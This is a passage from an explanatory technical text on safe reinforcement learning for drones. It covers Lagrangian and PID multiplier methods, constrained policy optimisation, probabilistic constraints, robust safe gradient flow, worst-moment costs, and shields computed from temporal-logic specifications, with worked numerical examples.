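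The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy, and nonconcave problems often have a duality gap. The proof works with occupancy measures. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their occupancy measures, so it earns their average return at their average cost. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, and every point on its curve has a matching Lagrange multiplier.

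Slater's condition cannot hold with a budget of $d=0$, since no policy can have a cost below zero. A zero budget also means that the term $J_c-d$ in the multiplier update is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall.

The basic theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore suppose that the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$, summed over the actions in each state. The gap is then at most

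$$\big(B_0+\lambda_\epsilon B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest reward and cost in a single step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the multiplier for a budget tightened by $B\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Take a largest reward of 12, a largest cost of 1, a multiplier of 88 and $\gamma=0.99$. With $\epsilon=0.00001$, the gap is at most 0.1 points. But once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.00005, the tightening uses up the entire budget of 0.005, no policy can meet the tightened version, and the bound becomes infinite. A small crash budget therefore demands an extremely accurate network before this theorem guarantees anything.

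Many networks used for control lack that flexibility. Paternain and colleagues concede that most output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over commands. Such a distribution has a single peak. If a drone is facing a tree and the distribution is wide enough to include both left and right, the commands in the middle steer the drone into the tree.

A further theorem shows that the alternating updates bring the dual value close to the optimum, but it assumes that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed error of the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier. This assumption is hard to meet with a neural network. Paternain and colleagues tested how inexact learning affects the result on a grid with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a longer route over a safe one. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier value, the gap between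 the dual value and the optimum effectively vanished. When they took only one learning step per value, the gap shrank more slowly and only to somewhere near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but with the coarsest policy representation it learned no successful route.

### The right price can give the wrong policy

The correct multiplier alone does not determine how often the aircraft should take the shortcut. With a fixed weight of 87, the shortcut in the route example scores $11.76-87\times 0.02=10.02$, so the best policy always takes it. With a weight of 89 it scores 9.98, and the best policy never takes it. At exactly 88 the routes tie, so every mixture of them earns the same penalised reward, and taking the shortcut on every flight scores as well as taking it on the quarter of flights that the budget allows.

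Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another region. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends as little time as it can in the two required regions. If either weight is above 1, it stays in one region permanently. They conclude that one cannot stop a Lagrangian method at some iteration and claim that its current policy is close to optimal, because any individual policy may be wrong even though the time average over all the policies is correct.

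One remedy is to average the policies from all of training, which generally requires storing all their networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier while the agent operates after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets every constraint.

This works for patrols, but it would be a strange way to prevent crashes. Suppose a drone in the route example updated its multiplier after every flight. With $\lambda$ just below 88, it would take the shortcut until it crashed, after about 50 flights on average. The crash would push $\lambda$ above 88, and the drone would switch to the detour. Each safe flight would lower $\lambda$ slightly, so after about 150 flights the drone would return to the shortcut. On average it would crash once every 200 flights, which is the rate the budget allows.

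### PPO-Lagrangian and its oscillations

PPO-Lagrangian combines the multiplier update with proximal policy optimisation, the standard training algorithm introduced earlier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a typical version. The program runs a batch of trials, estimates the average cost, updates $\lambda$ and then takes a PPO step on

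$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(J(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big)$$

The division prevents a large multiplier from causing destructively large changes to the network. At $\lambda=88$, it reduces the reward's weight to about 1%. The program keeps separate value estimates for reward and cost, because $\lambda$ may change too quickly for a combined estimate to follow.

The multiplier starts too low, usually at zero. In the route example with $\eta=100$, each update under the shortcut policy raises it by $100\times(0.02-0.005)=1.5$, so it needs 59 updates to pass 88. Until then, every policy crashes four times as often as the budget allows.

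A real network also takes time to switch routes. Suppose it needs 20 more updates to unlearn the shortcut after the multiplier passes 88, by which time the multiplier has climbed to about 118. Under the detour, the multiplier falls by only 0.5 per update, so it takes about 60 updates to return to 88, and the network needs another 20 to relearn the shortcut. The multiplier then swings between about 78 and 118. The policy uses the shortcut for a quarter of each cycle, but at almost any given moment it takes the same route every time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues recorded a similar delay in their patrol task, where the policy changed roughly 8,000 iterations after the multiplier had crossed its critical value.

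Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller. It rises as long as cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget, and it is then large enough to push cost well below it. Under simplifying assumptions, the equations are those of a mass on a spring with friction. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the tasks in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated ground-robot tasks.

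Because crashes are rare, the cost estimate is very noisy. With a true crash rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 flights contains no crash 61% of the time, and the policy appears perfectly safe. A single crash gives an estimated rate of 1%, twice the budget. The multiplier's updates therefore depend largely on chance unless the batches are much bigger or the designer uses a more frequent event as the cost.

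### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Engineers usually stop an integral controller from oscillating by making it a PID controller, which also reacts to the current error (the proportional term) and to its rate of change (the derivative term). Stooke and colleagues do the same with the multiplier. With $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$, their rule is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

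where $I_k$ is the running total of violations, kept at or above zero, and the three $K$ values are gains that the designer chooses. The proportional term raises the price as soon as a violation appears and removes it when the violation ends. The derivative term raises the price while cost is still climbing towards the limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons among hazards, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 while keeping reward high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the final reward fell. Adding the derivative term let cost approach its limit without overshooting. These results come from simulated ground robots, which can often touch a hazard and carry on, whereas a drone usually can't keep flying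 after it hits a tree.

The designer still has to choose the gains, and the right choice depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward in the route example becomes ten times larger, the budget stays at 0.5% but the correct multiplier becomes 880. The old gains then act as if they were ten times weaker, so the designer has to retune them. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

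*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term grows very quickly when the budget is tight and a new policy is unsafe. Suppose a new policy crashes on 90% of flights for 100 updates, with a budget of 0.5%. The running total reaches 89.5. If the policy then stops crashing, the total falls by only 0.005 per update and needs 17,900 updates to return to zero. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average of recent violations, so early crashes gradually lose their influence. But this average settles at the current violation, so when the policy exactly meets its budget, both the average and the Lagrange multiplier fall to zero. The multiplier could stay at 88 only if the policy stayed somewhat over budget.

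### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the current policy $\pi_k$ and look for the best policy near it whose predicted cost is within budget:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ &\mathbb E\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\kappa\end{aligned}$$

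The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$, and $A_c^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take. The KL divergence $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how far the action probabilities have moved, and $\kappa$ limits that change. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the predicted return matches the true return in both value and slope at the current policy, so the error stays small when the steps are small.

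Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the cost prediction can be:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With $\kappa=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_c=0.01$, the permitted excess is about 14. If the cost is the probability of a crash, it cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows a crash on every flight. Reducing the excess to 0.005, which would still double the crash budget, would require a $\kappa$ of about one billionth.

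The practical version of CPO also only approximates this update. It replaces return and cost with linear estimates, recomputes the multiplier from scratch at each step and checks the result against sampled data. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. The theorem does not cover the errors in these estimates, so the practical version has no proven safety guarantee.

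CPO nevertheless worked well in its original experiments, where simulated robots earned reward for running in a circle wider than the area they were supposed to stay in. It held cost close to the limit for most of training. With a Lagrangian method, a four-legged robot's cost rose sharply around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but greatly reduced its reward.

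Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with fixed penalties. With a penalty weight of 1, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn reward. This shows that results can be sensitive to the choice of weight, although they tried only three weights, and one between 1 and 5 might have done better.

Later evidence favours simpler methods. Stooke and colleagues report that plain Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better when Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared algorithms in Safety Gym in 2019. Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the Safety Gym comparison, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

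### What a budget permits

Even a perfect solution of the route example sends a quarter of flights down a route with four times the budgeted crash risk. Sending the other flights on the detour doesn't make the shortcut flights any safer for the people who live beneath them. An operator who wants every flight's crash risk below 0.5% needs a different constraint, and the only policy that satisfies it here is to take the detour every time.

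Expected cost also averages over the weather, so the budget holds only for the mix of conditions in training. If one flight in ten meets strong wind, a policy that crashes on 5% of those flights and never in calm air has an average crash rate of 0.5%. If it is deployed where three flights in ten are windy, the rate rises to 1.5% with the same policy and aircraft.

Meeting the constraint on average during training also doesn't guarantee that the network deployed on the drone meets it. Achiam and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods are guaranteed to meet the constraint only at convergence, and in the route example a saved network may well always take the shortcut. The team therefore has to test the particular network it deploys. About 600 independent flights without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is below 0.5%.

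Zeitler and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it is hard to choose a cost threshold that guarantees the system will never enter an unsafe state. They instead study constraints that must hold with probability one. For constraints of the form "always stay in the safe set", they cite a 2024 result by Miller and colleagues. If the model is finite and some policy can meet the constraint, there is an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find it with a suitably modified reward. In the route example, any crash penalty above 88 is enough. A fixed penalty can therefore express "never crash" in such a model, even though it cannot reproduce the best policy for "crash on at most 0.5% of flights".

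## Limiting collision probability and worst-moment risk in quadrotor training

A CMDP can also use a cost budget to limit the probability of a violation because, by the union bound, the chance of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. To keep the chance of a violation below 1% over a flight of 1,000 steps, it is enough to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01, an average of 0.00001 per step. For a limit $\delta$ over $T+1$ steps, the average is $\delta/(T+1)$.

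Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, proved that staying within this budget guarantees the limit. They also showed that the tightened problem has a solution if some policy leaves the safe set on at most a fraction $\delta/(T+1)$ of flights. In the example, that is one flight in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate the operator allows. A less safe policy may also fit the budget, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

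The union bound makes this budget stricter than necessary when violations last more than one step, and the gap grows the longer they last. If a drone that enters the safety margin takes 40 steps to get out again, a 1% chance of entering produces 0.4 unsafe steps per flight, which is 40 times the budget. To meet the budget, the drone could enter the margin on only one flight in 4,000. If the violation is a crash that ends the flight, there is never more than one unsafe step, so the budget is no stricter than a 1% limit on the chance of a crash.

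### Constraining the probability directly

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the reward lost by using the stricter budget. If the policy class is rich enough, the loss is at most about $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the tightened problem and measures how hard its constraint is to meet.

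They avoid the loss by training on the probability itself, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb P[\text{safe flight}]=\mathbb E\left[\mathbb 1\{\text{every state was safe}\}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

A flight that was safe throughout makes all its commands more likely, and any other flight contributes nothing. In a simulated navigation task with five obstacles and a target of 95% safe flights, the share of safe flights settled at that target during training. At equal safety, policies trained this way generally earned more reward than policies trained on the average number of safe steps.

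That task was easy in one respect, because it lasted only 20 steps and the policy moved a point by choosing its velocity. Each flight gives only one yes-or-no result about safety, so over 1,000 steps it is much harder to tell which command caused a failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from a team at Caltech, presents a method that accepts either kind of constraint. In the team's robot experiments, learning tended to stall under the direct chance constraint, possibly because the signal was so sparse, so the team trained on the tightened average instead.

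### Robust safe gradient flow

At every update, the Caltech method solves a small optimisation problem to find the best policy change that keeps the constraint under control, rather than using a Lagrange multiplier that builds up over training. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) developed an earlier version in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* and tested it on a simulated navigation task and on balancing a pole on a cart.

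Let $V(\theta)$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. For a chance constraint, $V$ is the probability of violation minus $\delta$, so negative values are safe. The method chooses a direction $\xi$ by solving

$$\min_\xi\ \tfrac12\,\|\xi-\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0$$

and then changes the network's parameters by $h\,\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. Ordinary training would use $\xi=\nabla J$, the direction in which return rises fastest. The constraint confines $\xi$ to a ball, so the solution is the point of the ball nearest to $\nabla J$. When the policy is safe, the ball contains zero, and leaving the policy alone is allowed. When the policy is unsafe, the ball excludes zero, so the policy has to change.

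For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable number, with $\nabla J=1$, $\nabla V=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. Raising the number improves return but makes violations more likely. If the policy is two percentage points inside its limit ($V=-0.02$), the largest permitted $\xi$ is 0.004, while the best value for return would be 1. Exactly at the limit, $\xi$ is zero. Two points over the limit, $\xi$ is about $-0.004$, which lowers return to make violations less likely.

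With exact gradients and small enough steps, this rule ensures that

$$V(\theta_{k+1})\le(1-\alpha h)\,V(\theta_k)$$

With the drone settings of $\alpha=0.1$ and $h=0.15$, each update removes at least 1.5% of any excess over the safety limit and uses up at most 1.5% of any remaining margin, so a policy that starts safe stays safe. Lagrangian methods don't guarantee this, because their multiplier responds only after violations have accumulated.

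The program first computes a complete PPO update and applies it unchanged if it satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, it uses the solution of the small optimisation problem.

### What the guarantee needs

The program has to estimate $V$ and its gradient from simulated flights, so the guarantee holds only up to an error. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy satisfies

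$$V(\theta_k)\ \le\ \zeta+\epsilon+\frac{(\sqrt n\,\zeta'+\epsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta-Lh)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the sampling error, which shrinks with more simulated flights, and $n$ is the number of parameters in the network. $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient of $V$ can change. The biases $\zeta$ (in the estimate of $V$) and $\zeta'$ (in the estimate of each component of its gradient) remain however many flights the program simulates.

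With no bias, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a negligible $Lh$, the drone settings give a bound of about one percentage point over the limit. Even small biases raise this bound a lot, because $\sqrt n$ multiplies them. The drone's network has three hidden layers of 256 units, and the connections between those layers alone have 131,072 parameters. A bias of 0.001 in each gradient component raises the bound to 70 percentage points.

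The number of flights required is also very large. The theorem asks for

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2nB^2\log(4n/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

flights per update, where $B$ is the largest possible gradient component in a single flight and $\bar\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails at that update. (A second condition, on the estimate of $V$, is much easier to meet.) These chances add up over training, which for the drone took about 4,000 updates. With $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a total failure chance of 5%, $N$ is about 64 billion. The actual training used 8,192 simulated drones, each flying for 24 steps, or a quarter of a second, between updates.

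The team admits that its experiments don't meet the conditions on rollouts and step size. It also has no tight estimate of the biases, which come from learned value estimates and several standard PPO shortcuts.

Discounting removes the probability guarantee as well. The drone experiment used $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 5% and flights of 1,000 steps. The exact form of the discounting correction divides by $\gamma^T$, which is so small here that the theorem gives only a vacuous upper bound of 115 on the probability of violation. Restoring the 5% guarantee would require a budget of about one unsafe step in 46 million. The experiments therefore show how well the algorithm works without formally certifying the policies it produced.

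### A Crazyflie among moving obstacles

In the drone task, a Crazyflie must hover at a target that moves every five seconds, in an arena where some obstacles drift at random and others head for the drone. The policy sends velocity commands 100 times a second. The safe set consists of positions at least 10 cm from the arena's edge and, after allowing for the drone's 5 cm radius, at least 10 cm from every obstacle.

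The budget of one unsafe step in 20,000 allows only about ten in each batch of 196,608 steps. The cost for safe steps also depends on how close the drone would come to an obstacle over the next half second if it kept its current velocity. This helps because the program attributes a violation to a command only when both fall within the same quarter-second stretch.

The team compared the method with PPO trained on penalties for entering the margin, for being within half a second of entering it, and for crashing or leaving the arena. The constrained policy kept a low violation rate throughout training and earned a comparable, though somewhat lower, return. The penalised policy violated the margin more often. Larger penalties made its training unstable, though the team grants that careful tuning might have made it safer. On the real Crazyflie, the constrained policy avoided obstacles, including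 two approaching at once, and stayed inside the arena. The team doesn't report the number of flights or a success rate, so the flights demonstrate the policy without measuring how reliable it is.

### A tuned penalty does as well

The fairest test of penalties in the same work used a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to imitate a human squatting without lowering its base below 0.4 m. Over five training runs per method, robust safe gradient flow was safer than CPO and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian and performed very similarly. PPO with a fixed safety penalty was about as safe and capable as robust safe gradient flow, but only when the team chose the right penalty weight from the several it tried.

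Theory predicts this result. Paternain and colleagues showed that, with a sufficiently rich policy and the average-based constraint, varying the penalty weight gives the same trade-offs between safety and return as varying the limit. A constraint saves the designer from searching for the right weight, which the Caltech team found depends heavily on the task, but it doesn't make better policies available.

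But the constrained method has its own settings. The team says that they needed little tuning in the drone experiment, but $\alpha$ was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, which is 5,000 times smaller. At the humanoid's value, the theorem guarantees only that an unsafe policy will lose about 6% of its excess during the entire squatting run. The policy did much better, so the value of $\alpha$ can't have come from the theorem.

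### Scoring a flight by its worst moments

Counting unsafe steps gives a brief graze and a head-on impact the same cost. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) use a cost that depends on distance, and combine the costs so that the worst moments dominate.

Training uses a differentiable simulator, which computes exactly how a small change in any command would alter the rest of the flight. The program can therefore calculate how each network parameter affects the drone's clearance, whereas PPO estimates these effects from random trials. The policy receives the exact position and radius of every obstacle and commands thrust and body rates. The simulated drone reaches each commanded rate within one 0.03-second step.

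If $z$ is the clearance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it, the cost is

$$c(z)=\big[1+(c_{\max}-1)\tanh(K\,S(-z))\big]\,e^{-b\,S(z)}$$

where $S(x)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$. Tan and colleagues set $c_{\max}=2$, $K=1$ and $b=4$. The cost is then 0.02 at a clearance of 1 m, 0.14 at 0.5 m, 0.97 at the surface and 1.46 half a metre inside. It can never exceed 2.

This upper limit on the cost stabilises training. When the team used an unbounded cost instead, a deep collision raised the Lagrange multiplier sharply but a safe flight barely lowered it, so the multiplier kept climbing. With the bounded cost, the increases and decreases were similar in size and the multiplier settled.

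The costs of a flight's $T$ steps go into a log-mean-exp:

$$C=\frac1\mu\log\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{\mu c_t}\right)$$

A small $\mu$ makes $C$ close to the average and a large $\mu$ makes it close to the maximum. Consider a flight with four costs, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another with a cost of 0.3 at every step. Both average 0.3. With $\mu=20$, the value used for time, the first flight scores

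$$\frac{1}{20}\log\frac{3e^{2}+e^{18}}{4}\approx 0.83$$

and the second still scores 0.3. On flights from several policies, Tan and colleagues checked how often a colliding flight would score higher than a collision-free one if each were picked at random. The log-mean-exp ranked such pairs correctly 99.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the total cost.

The score can still be lower than the flight's highest cost. In a 300-step flight, a single bad step counts for 0.285 less than its actual cost, because the mean divides the exponential of that cost by 300. The team's limit is 0.35, which is the cost at a clearance of 26 cm. A flight that scores 0.35 could have a clearance as small as 11 cm for one step.

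A second log-mean-exp combines the scores of the 256 flights in a batch, using $\mu=5$, which gives high scores much less weight than the first does. If most flights score 0.1, seven of the 256 could score 1.0, meaning that the drone's centre entered an obstacle, without the batch exceeding its limit. The constraint therefore doesn't set a collision probability, and although it strictly limits bad moments within a flight, it can still allow a few bad flights.

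### The update and its convergence theorem

The rest of the method is the Lagrangian scheme described earlier, except that the log-mean-exp $C$ replaces expected total cost and has a limit of 0.35. Gradient descent updates the policy using the exact gradient of $F+\lambda C$, where the task cost $F$ covers velocity tracking and smoothness.

Tan and colleagues prove that, for any small tolerance and however long training has already run, some later policy will have a constraint cost within that tolerance of the limit. This is weaker than convergence to a feasible policy, which is how they describe the result. Other policies, including the final one, may exceed the limit by any amount. The theorem doesn't guarantee when a near-feasible policy will appear or that it will fly well. Even a feasible policy may collide, as explained above, because feasibility here only requires the batch score to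 be within its limit.

The analysis also assumes that the multiplier's step size becomes vanishingly small compared with the policy's. In training, the step sizes were 0.05 for the multiplier and 0.0005 for the policy, which the paper describes as practical choices that don't follow the analysis. A sensible response is to save many networks during training and test each one.

### The penalty had fewer collisions

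The comparison covers 10,240 simulated flights among four cylinders at about 1 m/s. The main baseline is the penalty from *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), which multiplies a proximity term by the speed of approach. The team also trained with its own cost function using three fixed weights, and tested CGPO, a constrained method that limits the total cost over a flight.

| Training method | Reached goal | Entered an obstacle | 5th-percentile clearance | Task cost |
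|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach-speed penalty | 100% | 0.00% | 66.5 cm | 1.70 |
| Approach-speed penalty, with PPO | 90.5% | 0.18% | 50.4 cm | 3.48 |
| Fixed weight of 4 | 100% | 99.23% | −66.2 cm | 0.34 |
| Fixed weight of 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% | −4.4 cm | 6.76 |
| Fixed weight of 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% | 8.1 cm | 12.05 |
| CGPO, limit of 5 | 10.3% | 4.12% | 4.2 cm | 6.40 |
| CGPO, limit of 40 | 97.7% | 92.75% | −66.4 cm | 0.52 |
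| Adjusted multiplier | 100% | 0.44% | 1.8 cm | 1.17 |

An unsafe flight can still count as "Reached goal", because a simulated drone can pass through an obstacle and carry on. The policy with a fixed weight of 4 passed through obstacles on almost every flight and still counts as 100% successful.

The ordinary penalty produced no collisions, while the constrained method produced about 45. The constrained policy had a 31% lower task cost because it flew much closer to the obstacles. On one flight in 20, the drone's centre came within 1.8 cm of a surface. Clearance is measured from the centre of mass, so a real drone on that path would have hit the obstacle unless the designer had enlarged the obstacles in advance.

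The constrained policy also exceeded its limit of 0.35, with an average score of 0.571 on these flights. The test used only routes with obstacles in the way, which may be harder than the training mix.

Adjusting the multiplier during training worked much better than using fixed weights on the same cost. The final multiplier was 2.29, lower than any of the fixed weights, yet the policy was far safer than the one trained with a fixed weight of 4, so the final weight alone can't explain the improvement. The multiplier started at 8, so the policy may have learned to go around obstacles early in training and kept doing so as the multiplier fell. If so, the advantage came from the schedule, and a designer could try a similar schedule with an ordinary penalty.

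### Denser scenes and real flights

The ranking changed when the team doubled the number of obstacles to eight and reduced the smallest gap from 1.4 m to 0.5 m. Over 2,112 flights, the constrained policy reached the goal 99.0% of the time and the penalised policy only 58.3%. The penalised policy may have done worse because it had learned to keep about 66 cm away from everything, which is possible in a 1.4 m gap but not in a 0.5 m one. This is a simpler explanation than Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a fixed penalty may need retuning for new surroundings. The constrained policy is also fixed once training ends, since the multiplier is not used in flight.

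Neither policy was safe in these scenes. On the worst 5% of flights, the quadrotor's centre went at least 19 cm into an obstacle under the constrained policy and at least 38 cm under the penalised policy.

Without retraining the constrained policy, the team then ran it in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with the PX4 flight-control software. Over 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion rose from 0.1 mm in the training simulator to 19 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. The policy also flew a real quadrotor through ten of those cases, using position data from a motion-capture system, and never entered an obstacle. With only ten flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The average score was 0.836, meaning the drone's centre typically passed within about 4 cm of an obstacle's surface.

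These obstacles were virtual cylinders with physical objects standing in for them, and the policy received exact information about them. On a separate 12-leg course with corridors as narrow as 1.01 m, the drone reached every waypoint but cut 8 cm into a virtual cylinder on one leg. Tan and colleagues propose enlarging the obstacles to allow for such errors. On each side of a gap, the enlargement would have to cover the 97 mm seen in Gazebo plus the drone's radius, leaving very little room to fly through a half-metre gap.

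## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions with a model of the surroundings

A shield checks actions during flight, which constrained training does not do, and blocks any that could lead to a violation. A program computes the shield in advance from a formal specification and a model of the surroundings, which usually has finitely many states.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains shielding with a delivery drone on a grid. The drone moves one cell at a time, some cells contain buildings, and a southwest wind sometimes pushes the drone diagonally to the northeast. The policy chooses cells rather than rotor speeds, so the lower layers of the control stack have to carry out each move. A guarantee about the grid applies to a real drone only if those layers carry out the moves as the model assumes.

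### From a specification to a list of unsafe states

The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, $\square$ means "always" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". "Never crash into a building" becomes

$$\square\,\neg\,\text{crash}$$

The specification can also include a deadline, such as reaching the target within 30 minutes. Both are safety properties, because any violation shows up after a finite time. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because the drone might still arrive however long it has wandered. A shield can help with liveness by keeping the drone out of states from which it can't arrive, such as having too little battery, but something else has to steer the drone to its destination.

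A program turns the specification into an automaton, a small machine that records whatever matters about the past, and combines it with the model. For a deadline, the automaton is a clock, so each state becomes a cell and a time. Counting from 0 to 30 minutes multiplies the number of states by 31. Even a complicated safety specification then becomes a list of states to avoid. In the drone example, the drone must avoid cells 5A and 5B, which contain a building.

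### A game against the wind

If the drone must be safe whatever the wind does, the program can treat the wind as an opponent in a two-player game. The drone chooses a direction, and then the wind chooses whether to push. For example, if the drone goes north from cell 3A, the wind's move determines whether it arrives in 3B or 4B.

The program works backwards from the unsafe states $U$. At each round it adds every state in which the wind can answer any action by sending the drone to a state already on the list:

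$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{\,s:\ \text{for every } a \text{ there is a } w \text{ with } f(s,a,w)\in D_k\,\}$$

Here $w$ is the wind disturbance and $f(s,a,w)$ is the resulting state. The computation stops when a round adds nothing new, and its running time is proportional to the size of the model. The states that remain form the winning region, which is the largest control-invariant set in the model. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the drone in this region under every possible wind disturbance.

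In the example, the first round adds cell 4A. Going east from there hits the building with or without a gust. Going north leads to 4B in calm air, but a gust sends the drone into 5B. The shield must therefore also block going east from 3A, because that leads to 4A in calm air, even though a gust would carry the drone to 4B. Going north from 3A is allowed if 3B and 4B are in the winning region. A filter that blocked only immediate crashes would let the drone enter 4A, where it has no safe move.

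This part of the example considers only moves north and east. If the drone could also hover reliably, cell 4A would be safe. But a real drone may enter it too fast to stop, so the designer has to add velocity to the state, which makes the model much larger.

Koenighofer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a grid where one drone delivers packages and another tries to collide with it. Over five training runs, the shielded policy never crashed and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one. The unshielded policy eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward. The comparison is uneven because the shield had a complete model of both drones' movements, while the unshielded policy had to learn about them by crashing. The experiment shows that a good model can prevent many crashes during training, but not that shielding leads to a better final policy.

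### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. The usual technique is action masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If a policy would go east 70% of the time and north 30% of the time, and the shield forbids east, the masked policy always goes north. PPO and some other algorithms have versions that accept a mask.

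In post-shielding, the policy chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice. This works with any learning algorithm, but the program can credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose the policy chooses east in 3A and the shield sends the drone north. If the program records the resulting reward under "east", the policy learns that east is a good choice. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the drone took. Replacements can also slow exploration. A designer can reduce this effect by having the shield pick a safe action close to the original or the policy's second choice.

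Pre-shielding avoids the confusion but is harder to apply to continuous commands. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, lists action masking only for discrete actions. For continuous commands, a filter can instead look for the nearest safe command (projection), as control barrier functions do. There is little evidence on which approach leads to better learning. The survey cites one application study in which masking converged slightly faster than projection, and another in which the masked policy reached its goal less often. That masked policy had only three actions to choose from, which may explain the difference.

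If the shield doesn't change during training, the surroundings and the shield together form an MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges. But a very restrictive shield can prevent the policy from finding good routes.

### Replacing the worst case with probabilities

Treating the wind as an opponent gives a freak gust the same importance as a common one. A probabilistic shield uses the MDP's transition probabilities instead. For each state, the program computes $x_h(s)$, the lowest crash probability that any choice of actions can achieve over the next $h$ steps:

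$$x_h(s)=\min_a\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s')$$

This is always 1 for a building, and $x_0$ is 0 for every other cell. The sum for an action is the risk of taking that action and then flying as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a limit $\varepsilon$.

Suppose each move goes as planned with probability 0.9 and the wind pushes the drone diagonally with probability 0.1. If 3B and 4B carry no risk, the published equations give

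$$\begin{aligned}\text{4A, east:}\quad &0.9\times1+0.1\times1=1\\ \text{4A, north:}\quad &0.9\times0+0.1\times1=0.1\\ \text{3A, east:}\quad &0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0=0.09\\ \text{3A, north:}\quad &0.9\times0+0.1\times0=0\end{aligned}$$

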